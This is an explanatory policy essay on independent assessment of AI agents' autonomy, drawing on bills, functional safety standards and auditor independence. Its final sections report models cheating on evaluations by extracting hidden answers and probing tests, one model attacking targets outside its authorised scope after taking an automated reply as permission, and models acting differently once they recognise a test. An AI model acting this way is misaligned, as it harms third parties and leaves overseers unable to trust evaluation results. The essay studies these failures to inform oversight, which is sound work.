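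Suppose the body gives the retailer's agent 1,000 requests, 200 of them above the $100 limit, and requires it to complete 90%. Without approvals, the agent completes 800 and leaves the other 200 waiting for a clerk. With approvals, it completes them all, which puts it at level 4. If the body had set the pass mark at 75%, the same agent would have passed without approvals and been rated level 5. Certificates would be hard to compare unless every tester used the same pass mark and similar tasks.

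A more serious problem is that the test measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, while the certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without help. An agent that pays every refund without asking, and gets a third of them wrong, would fail alone but might succeed once a user began rejecting its mistakes. The tester would then place it at level 4, even though nothing makes it wait for approval in ordinary use. The body's private tests would have to catch this.

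Even an accurate certificate would not show that the certified level is safe. The retailer's agent could hold a valid level 4 certificate and still send 400 refunds a week to the wrong people. Feng and colleagues do not claim that a certificate shows safety, but they suggest that an autonomy case could strengthen a safety case, for instance by showing that an agent will consult a person before acting in certain high-stakes situations. The retailer could use such evidence to show that its agent will not split large claims to avoid the clerks.

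### Laws and bills to December 2026

Legislators have mostly written rules for the companies that build very powerful models or for the people who assess them. None of the measures below clearly makes a rise in autonomy itself a reason for a new assessment.

In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that regulate outside assessors, according to Jefferson Public Radio. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. As described, neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator, so giving an AI system more autonomy would not trigger an outside assessment under either law. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies.

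Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits. IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies this requirement as the main difference between SB 315 and similar transparency laws in California and New York. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 315 among the state frontier safety laws that the bill would override. These descriptions of SB 315 are too brief to show whether a developer that only widened an agent's permissions would need a new audit. The retailer would presumably not need one, since it does not develop foundation models.

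The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to involve independent external evaluators when a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, but it allows exceptions. In the comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the code fully covers unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the California and New York laws cover it only in part. That category could include an agent that oversteps its permissions. But the code's commitments apply to the model's provider, so the retailer could raise its refund limit without involving an evaluator.

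The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that sets developers' duties by size. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the past three years, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year it would have to hire a third party to audit whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework, governance and safeguards are adequate.

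The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, welcomes this second check because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. A compliance audit alone, like the outside audit in the White House accord, would not show whether the company's rules are good enough. The bill's verifiers would report at least every six months, see unredacted records, and examine models that the company uses only internally.

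If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The verifier would not decide whether a model may go on sale, which keeps assessment separate from approval. But the bill's standard mixes the two, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor can estimate how many people a model might harm, but deciding which benefits justify that risk is a policy choice, much like the retailer's choice between clerks' time and wrong refunds.

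Under the bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment after a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is nearly circular, because it uses the need for an assessment to identify the changes that can trigger one. The Under Secretary would have to write clearer criteria within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and these could cover wider permissions. A verifier would have seven days to report if it concluded that changes to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

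The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be theft if a person did it. But the incident would have to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The campaign group Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill partly because frontier systems are beginning to take autonomous action. Even so, a very large developer could give its agents much more freedom and wait for the next six-monthly report, unless the verifier or the Under Secretary stepped in.

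The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear what form AI legislation would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

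A competing bill would give the job to the government. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain powerful models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

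Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, while Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can retain enough experts. Gottheimer's point about clearances is strongest for weapons, where an assessor may need classified information to recognise a dangerous answer. Clearances matter much less when assessing an agent that deletes files or pays the wrong people, and the NSA's review would not cover those failures. Associated Press noted on 4 December that the September accord that promised outside auditors remains voluntary.

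## The case for independence in proportion to risk, as in functional safety

The bills in Congress would apply to a few companies that build very powerful models, and would leave most other autonomy changes to whoever approves them now. For emergency shutdown systems, railway signals and mining machines, someone who did not build the safety system must assess it, and the more harm a failure could do, the more independent of the developer that assessor must be. A colleague may be enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but the assessor must come from an independent organisation if a failure could kill many people.

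The rule belongs to functional safety, the discipline concerned with electronic and software controls that people rely on to prevent accidents. A typical control measures the pressure in a tank and closes a valve before the tank bursts. According to Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, such controls used simple electrical relays before the 1980s, and many engineers objected when programmable controllers began to replace relays. Software was harder to understand and check than wiring. A fault could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered it, and an update could introduce another. Industry groups eventually agreed on the standard IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. People now raise similar objections to AI agents, but a shutdown controller is far simpler because it runs a program that its engineers wrote and can read.

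### How removing a person raises the requirement

Under IEC 61508, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how reliably it must work. A function that acts only in an emergency may fail at most once in 10 emergencies at SIL 1, once in 100 at SIL 2, once in 1,000 at SIL 3 and once in 10,000 at SIL 4.

Suppose the online retailer also runs driverless trucks in its warehouse. An attendant watches the trucks and can stop them. Each truck also has a scanner that stops it automatically if someone is too close. About once a year, someone steps into a truck's path and would be seriously injured if nothing stopped the truck. The retailer will tolerate at most one such injury in 5,000 years. If the attendant prevents nine in ten of these accidents, a scanner has to prevent the injury about once in ten years. To meet the retailer's target, the scanner can fail in at most one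 of every 500 such emergencies, which puts it at SIL 2.

Now the retailer wants to run the trucks without an attendant. The warehouse will depend on a scanner every year, so the scanner may fail only once in 5,000 emergencies, which is SIL 3. The retailer has not changed the scanner, but the increase in autonomy makes it more critical, and SIL 3 also requires a more independent assessor.

The result depends heavily on the guess about how many accidents the attendant prevents. If tired attendants prevent only half of them, the scanner already needed SIL 3 while the attendants were there. The retailer makes that guess itself, and an optimistic guess lets it use a less independent assessor. IEC 61508 partly guards against this by having the assessor examine the hazard analysis as well as the finished system.

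### What a functional safety assessment involves

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts IEC 61508 for mining equipment. The guidance comes from NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, and is free to read, unlike the standard itself. Under this guidance, the assessor starts with a description of the system and with its safety file, which collects evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The developer also provides evidence of its quality system, any service record for the equipment, and access to qualified staff.

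The assessor reviews the documents and the hazard analysis, and checks how the developer controlled changes during design and production. The assessor then traces each risk from the analysis, through the design, to the test meant to show it is under control. Finally, the assessor chooses some of the tests and watches the developer's staff run them. At the warehouse, the assessor might ask to see a fully loaded truck brake on a wet floor. The retailer's engineers would still run the tests, but they couldn't show only the ones they expected to pass.

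An early draft of the standard from IEC (1997) gives assessors access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment, which is far more access than most outside evaluators of AI models get. Assessors must also consider the software tools that engineers used to design the system, and at least one assessment must take place before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

An assessment ends in acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. For instance, the assessor might accept the trucks only for dry floors until the retailer improves their brakes. Sammarco and Fries have the assessor list every safety claim that lacks enough support and the actions that would lead to acceptance. The developer is responsible for completing those actions. In the IEC draft, the result is a recommendation, so a manager or regulator still has to make the policy decision.

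Lundteigen writes that one or two people typically spend a few days preparing for a functional safety assessment, then one or two days on the visit and interviews. They check selected documents and ask questions from a checklist, such as whether a system stays in its safe state until someone resets it. In the process industry, which includes chemical plants, an assessment is required before start-up and at intervals during operation, perhaps every five years. She also recommends earlier assessments, because design errors cost more to correct later.

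A few days are enough only because the developer has already tested the system against a detailed specification and kept the records. An equally short visit to the developer of a new AI agent would probably establish much less. Even a highly independent assessor can do a shallow assessment, which is why the AI Assurance Levels are based on how much an auditor has examined rather than who employs the auditor.

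Each assessment covers one system in one application. Sammarco and Fries give the example of a particular make and model of mining machine at a particular mine. The assessor can reuse earlier results after examining the effect of any differences. The retailer could use much of its first assessment at a second warehouse, but someone would still have to check the floors, the lighting and how people move around.

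### Person, department or organisation

IEC 61508 defines three degrees of independence. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation, which the mining guidance calls a "third party", also has separate management and other resources.

| SIL | Mining guidance highly recommends | IEC draft sets as a minimum |
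|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person; independent department | Independent person, or independent department in harder cases |
| 3 | Independent department; third party | Independent department, or independent organisation in harder cases |
| 4 | Level not used | Independent organisation |

At SIL 3, both documents advise against relying on an independent person from the same department. A company that departs from the IEC draft's minimum should record its reasons. The 2010 edition kept the same pattern, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

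The mining guidance has a different number of levels from IEC 61508 and also defines them differently. Sammarco and Fries define each SIL by the harm that a failure could cause, including injury, property damage and interruptions to work. Injuries range from those that need no emergency treatment at SIL 1 to life-threatening ones at SIL 3. In IEC 61508, an engineer considers possible harm when choosing a SIL, but the level itself describes how reliable the safety function must be. The mining guidance also recommends more than one degree of independence at SIL 2 and SIL 3, without the standard's either-or rule for choosing between them.

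That rule depends on five factors in the IEC draft. An assessor should be more independent when the developer lacks experience with similar designs, the system is more complex, its design or technology is new, or its features are not standardised. Sammarco and Fries add a lack of service history. If the retailer's trucks use a laser scanner that warehouses have relied on for years, another department could assess them at SIL 3. If the retailer replaces the scanner with a camera and an AI model that recognises people, several of these factors apply and an independent organisation would be more appropriate.

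Nearly all the factors apply to a new AI agent, but few people could say what SIL it needs, since the level assumes a defined safety function and a target failure rate. The IEC draft has another table that would be easier to use. It covers stages such as hazard analysis and operation, and sets the assessor's independence by the worst likely consequence:

- Minor injury requires an independent person.
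- One death, or serious permanent injury to one or more people, requires an independent person or department.
- Several deaths require an independent department or organisation.
- Very many deaths require an independent organisation.

This table can be applied without a failure rate. It would require nothing for the retailer's refund agent, which can lose money but can't injure anyone. An agent that adjusts the doses of hospital patients could kill one of them, and because the agent is novel, the table would point to an independent department. But if 500 hospitals use the same agent and a faulty update kills one patient in each, the supplier should have planned for 500 deaths, even though each hospital might have planned for only one. Anyone who applies the table to AI therefore has to count the harm across all the copies of a system.

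Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that assessment arrangements acceptable at SIL 2 may not be independent enough at SIL 3, and that many companies discover this late in a project, when the assessors already belong to the delivery team. Intertek sells independent assessments and offers no figures, so it is hard to know how common the problem is. But the warning fits the warehouse, where the required degree of independence rises as soon as the attendant leaves, even if nobody is working on the scanner.

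### Independence in method, management and money

The degrees in IEC 61508 describe where an assessor works. They say less about what an assessor must be free to do. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts, and NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* sets out the space agency's version of the same three. (IV&V stands for independent verification and validation.)

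Technical independence means that the assessors had no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem it should solve. Without it, they are likely to miss the same things the developer missed, such as the fraudster's empty box.

Managerial independence means that the assessors work outside the organisation that develops the system and manages the project. They decide what to examine, how and when, and they can report their findings without the developer's approval. These choices matter because the developer's team may be hundreds of times larger, so the assessors can examine only a small part of the software. Without managerial independence, even an excellent assessor may spend a month on the safest part of the system or have the report held back until after the launch. SecureBio brought its own experts to Astra, but OpenAI controlled how many days they had.

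Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the assessment budget and provides enough money to finish the work. Otherwise a developer could end an awkward investigation by refusing to pay for another month, without disputing its findings.

NASA argues that a development team can't be fully objective about its own work, however many people it adds. It reports that independent reviewers found problems in the software of the space shuttle and the International Space Station well after both were in operation, although some of the agency's best engineers had worked on them. NASA has an independent-review programme to justify, and it doesn't say how many problems the reviewers found or compare them with a second internal team. Still, the UK and US government tests of AI models produced a similar result.

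The loss of NASA's space shuttle Columbia shows why safety staff need managerial and financial independence. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights too, contrary to the design requirements, and managers had gradually come to accept it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule and budget as well as the technical requirements and exceptions to them. The people who wanted to keep to the launch schedule could therefore relax the rules that might delay it, and the safety staff who might have objected depended on the programme for funding.

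In its report that August, the board recommended an independent technical engineering authority. The authority would set technical requirements, have sole power to grant exceptions, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme costs. NASA later gave separate technical authorities responsibility for engineering, safety and health.

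The board wanted to take certain decisions and their funding away from the people under pressure to launch, but it did not ask for this authority to sit outside NASA. The authority would also approve as well as assess, since it could grant exceptions. The retailer has a similar problem if its head of customer service, who wants to save clerks' time, can also decide that a failed refund test doesn't matter. It could fix this without hiring anyone by giving that decision to the head of finance.

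### Cars, railways and autonomous products

Other safety standards also allow internal assessors, but with different safeguards. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D (automotive safety integrity levels). It has four grades of independence for checks on safety work:

- I0: the check is only a recommendation, but a different person must carry it out if it takes place.
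- I1: a different person must carry it out.
- I2: the person must come from another team, with a different direct superior.
- I3: the person must come from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product.

For the functional safety assessment itself, the standard requires I3 at ASIL D and I2 at ASIL C, applies I0 at ASIL B, and has no requirement at ASIL A. A carmaker can therefore assess even its most critical systems internally, provided the assessor does not answer to whoever decides to release the car. The distinction between teams and departments is useful for AI companies, where a safety team may have its own name and manager but answer to the same executive as the product team.

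EN 50129, a railway signalling standard, puts more weight on whom the assessor reports to. The 2003 edition let the railway safety authority accept an assessor from the supplier or the customer, provided the assessor was completely independent of the project team, had the authority's authorisation and reported directly to it. This would make it harder for a supplier's manager to suppress bad news, even if the supplier paid the assessor's salary.

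UL 4600 (2020) covers products that operate without a human driver, such as self-driving cars. The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor judges whether it is complete and well supported. The assessor may work for the developer if sufficiently independent of the people who built the product. The standard sets no pass marks for driving, so the developer must justify its own criteria. This makes the standard easier to adapt to new technology than a fixed list of tests, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgment. An assessor who wants to please the developer therefore has more room to do so than one who checks a car against a required stopping distance.

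### Can part of the same company be independent?

Even the "independent organisation" that IEC 61508 requires at SIL 4 may belong to the developer's company. A note in the 1997 draft says that a company with its own experts in risk assessment may be able to use them, if they are separate from the main developers in management and other resources. IEC guidance from 2005, reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, gives the same explanation and adds that some companies may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. For example, a start-up whose six engineers all worked on an agent would need someone from outside to assess it.

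The mining guidance can mislead customers because its definition of "third party" includes a division or subsidiary of the developer. Someone who reads that a third party has assessed a machine may not realise that the assessor belongs to the same corporate group as the developer.

Brundage and colleagues reject this arrangement for frontier AI and want auditors to be outside organisations, free from commercial and political influence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, instead treats outside assessment as an addition to internal review. It says that outsiders can confirm safety claims, supply expertise and add "robust methodological independence" in appropriate contexts. Methodological independence matters, but it covers only the technical part of independence, and a developer could grant it while controlling the budget and timetable.

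A well-separated internal division might find mistakes nearly as well as an outside firm, but its staff are less well protected from conflicts of interest. If an assessor at an AI company owns $1 million of its shares, and delaying a release would reduce their value by 10%, an unfavourable finding that causes the delay would cost the assessor $100,000, whichever department they work in. The assessor's division and the one it assesses also answer to the same chief executive, who can overrule or reorganise either.

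An internal division also does little to convince customers and insurers, who can't see whether it is really separate from the developers. In many industries that use IEC 61508, companies must also satisfy a regulator. Lundteigen notes that they must give the authorities evidence of safety or lose access to the market. Most AI developers face no comparable check on a change in autonomy. If they adopted the rule that internal assessors can count as independent, they would have the standard's flexibility without the regulatory oversight that often accompanies it.

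An assessor who works for another company isn't necessarily independent. NASA's own facility usually reviews software for its missions, so contractors don't control the reviewers. But NASA sometimes lets a contractor choose and hire the reviewing firm. This makes it harder for NASA to learn what the reviewers found and whether their work is good, because they are under contract to the company whose software they are reviewing. NASA may set up a surveillance team to check that the review is taking place and that the findings reach the people who need them. In NASA's experience, an outside firm hired by the developer can need more supervision than a separate part of the customer's organisation.

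The engineers' rule seems right for the refund agent and probably for the warehouse trucks, where a separate department can do most of what an outsider could. Brundage and colleagues have the better argument when thousands of businesses rely on a model they cannot inspect.

### What independence could mean for AI assessors

An outside assessor also needs protection from the developer's influence. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give outsiders access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Under IEEE 1012, these would be failures of managerial independence.

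Their proposals begin with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and developers. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would face a cooling-off period. Auditors could choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the results of tests the company had selected. The company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that similarly sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

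Disclosure is only a partial remedy, because a customer who learns that an auditor owns shares in a developer still has to decide how much to trust the report. Financial auditors have stricter rules. In the United States, an accounting firm can't own shares in a company it audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also generally bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit during the previous year. Under EU law, if a listed company, bank or insurer provides more than 15% of an auditor's fees for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it.

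The ban on shares would be easy to copy, but a 15% limit would be harder because so few companies build frontier models. An evaluator funded entirely by audit fees would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15% of its revenue, and only six companies signed the White House accord. An organisation with $4 million in annual revenue would reach the limit with one $600,000 AAL-1 audit. The rule would favour large accounting and certification firms, which have many other clients but may know less about AI. Evaluators could also seek grants from foundations or governments, though they may have their own views about how dangerous AI is.

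Cooling-off periods have a similar drawback. Many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that need assessing. If each had to wait a year before joining an auditor, the few dozen organisations in the field would find it even harder to grow. A less restrictive rule would let them join at once but bar them from auditing their former employer for a year or two. This would protect against personal loyalties and remaining shareholdings, but not against habits of thought common across the industry.

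### The EU rule for self-evolving safety components

For some machines, the EU requires third-party assessment according to a fixed list rather than a sliding scale of risk. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the EU's older law on machinery. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that require third-party assessment. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles and guards for certain moving parts. The other two are safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in to ensure safety functions.

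The third party must be a notified body, so an internal division that counts as an independent organisation under IEC 61508 would not qualify. The EU rule applies based on the technology inside the safety component, regardless of its SIL, whereas the engineers' rule depends mainly on how much relies on that component. If the retailer's trucks used a self-evolving camera system to stop for people, the manufacturer would need an outside assessment even if the trucks moved slowly and an attendant watched them. Removing the attendant would not in itself bring trucks with an ordinary laser scanner into these categories, even though it could raise the scanner's requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

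The rule's scope is also unclear because, as Intertek (2025) points out, the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase might cover only systems that continue to learn after installation, or it might include models that changed during training but have stayed fixed since. Most machine-learning systems in use are fixed. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could avoid the compulsory assessment by freezing its camera model before sale, although a frozen model can still fail to recognise someone carrying a large box. On the broad reading, almost any trained model that performs a safety function would need assessment by a notified body. According to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers and notified bodies will soon have to choose between these readings.

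## The case that no assessment can yet verify an AI agent's safety

A notified body assessing a trained camera model still has to decide how much testing is enough. Some researchers and engineers think nobody can yet make that decision well for AI agents. They doubt that an outsider using today's methods would learn much more than the developer does, and they fear that a certificate would make people less careful.

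### What a weak test adds

Suppose half the agents that suppliers send to an assessor are unsafe. The assessor's tests pass every safe agent but catch only three in ten of the unsafe ones. Of every 100 agents, 85 pass, and 35 of those are unsafe. A customer who buys a certified agent therefore has a 41% chance of getting an unsafe one, compared with 50% for an untested agent. The tests help a little, but a customer who takes the certificate as proof and removes the clerks who check the agent's work may well end up worse off than one who never saw the certificate.

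In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen warned of "checkbox exercises" that create false confidence. She runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta. In the Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), she and two colleagues warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the main sources of risk or protect AI companies more than the public, though they grant that outside assessment sounds like common sense.

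One of their examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring software, which they think was too narrow in scope to change much. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke it.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper also warns about capture, in which the people who check an industry come to serve it, and about "regulatory moats", rules that keep competitors out. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI could easily afford a $600,000 audit, but a start-up with six engineers might give up. The paper adds that industry's proposals mostly address catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.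 If the retailer's agent refused more refunds to customers who write poor English, an assessor looking for cyberattacks would miss this.

Bogen also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A damning report achieves little if managers can ignore it. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after a verifier's warning.

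Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to the documents that assessors read. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She cites the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case missed a fatal fire hazard. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. At the retailer, a team trying to show that the agent stops fraud might collect 500 fraudulent claims that it refused, but a team asking how a fraudster could get paid is more likely to think of the empty box.

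An outside assessor who mainly reads the first team's argument may never think of the box either. Some supporters of safety cases accept the criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want authors to search for "defeaters" (reasons their own argument might be wrong) and record how they dealt with each one. This should help with hazards that somebody can imagine, but it doesn't estimate how often an agent will fail.

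### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose an assessor runs n independent trials of an agent and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. The retailer handles 10,000 refund requests a week, which gives these testing times:

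| Highest failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Nearly 6 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Some 58 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the assessor would need more trials, about 47,000, to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

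An agent that adjusts hospital patients' doses might need a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, though a refund agent doesn't. If 500 hospitals each let the dosing agent make 100 adjustments a day, it makes 50,000 a day. One dangerous mistake in 10,000 adjustments would then endanger five patients a day, while one in 10 million would endanger about two a year.

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago. Some aircraft controls must not fail dangerously more than once in a billion hours. Testing that claim would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that nobody could establish such figures by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that if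 testers have no other reason to trust a system, three weeks without a failure gives it only about an even chance of running for another three. They also doubted that evidence about how engineers had designed and written the software could provide the missing assurance.

Cars are allowed to fail more often, but they still need a great deal of testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

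An outside assessor needs just as many clean trials as the developer does. Unlike with cars, an assessor can run thousands of copies of software at once, but long tasks are expensive. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* described a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and 30 million would cost about $5 billion. AISI ran the model 12 times, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If an assessor watched 12 equally long runs for dangerous behaviour and saw none, the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

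### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, but trials of AI agents often aren't. An assessor might write 300 refund requests and use software to produce 100 variations of each. If the agent treats all the variations of a request the same way, the resulting 30,000 trials provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The assessor would report a bound of 1 in 10,000 when the evidence supports 1 in 100.

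The trials also have to resemble later use. A fraudster who finds a sentence that persuades the agent to pay will use it again and tell other people, so a failure that appeared once in 30,000 tests might occur hundreds of times the following week. Braking tests largely avoid this problem because wet roads don't change to exploit a car's weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less accurate as evaluators move from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together.

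The agent must also stay the same. If its supplier updates the model six times a year, the retailer collects about 87,000 requests between updates. Even if the agent handles them all perfectly, the bound can't fall below about 1 in 29,000 before the next update. Some of the old evidence will still be relevant, but nobody can reliably say how much. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, accept that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

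Finally, somebody has to recognise each failure. If an agent refunds a customer who returned an empty box, the refund looks correct until a warehouse worker opens the box. If the assessor mismarks one request in 1,000, even 30 million trials can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 10 million.

### Three measurements of one model

In June 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR tries to measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon measures capability, so even a precise figure wouldn't show whether an agent stays within its permissions. But developers and governments use such measurements to decide how dangerous a model could be.

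The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
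| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Each choice is defensible. Cheating should count as failure if the aim is to measure how much honest work the model can do, and as success if the aim is to measure what it can achieve by any means. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, though it may seem neutral. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

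METR nevertheless concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an outsider's judgement rather than the independent measurement a customer might have wanted.

Models also cheat on tasks other than METR's. In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. AISI has people review the transcripts before publication, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has gone unnoticed in the results it reports. However, reviewers can only remove the cheating they recognise.

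Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building the simulated company network for its December test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A mistake in the network's router had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI stressed that the results show only the models' minimum capabilities, but a safety claim usually requires knowing the most they can do.

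### How often Astra left its authorised scope

A more direct test of safety checks whether an agent stays within its limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people will install) on targets outside its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

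After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The retailer's agent could make a similar mistake if it asked a clerk for permission and received an out-of-office message.

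OpenAI's own tests seem to conflict with AISI's finding that Astra oversteps far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model. OpenAI's safety overview says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. Both results could be correct, since office work differs from a hacking exercise with the safeguards off. But a business choosing between the two models can't tell from either set of tests which result applies to its own office.

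The rate of zero for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain. If AISI had run that model 50 times, for instance, finding no attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of about 6%, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. The model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. Drivers similarly slow down when they see a police car, so an examiner who observes them only near police cars will have a poor estimate of their usual speed.

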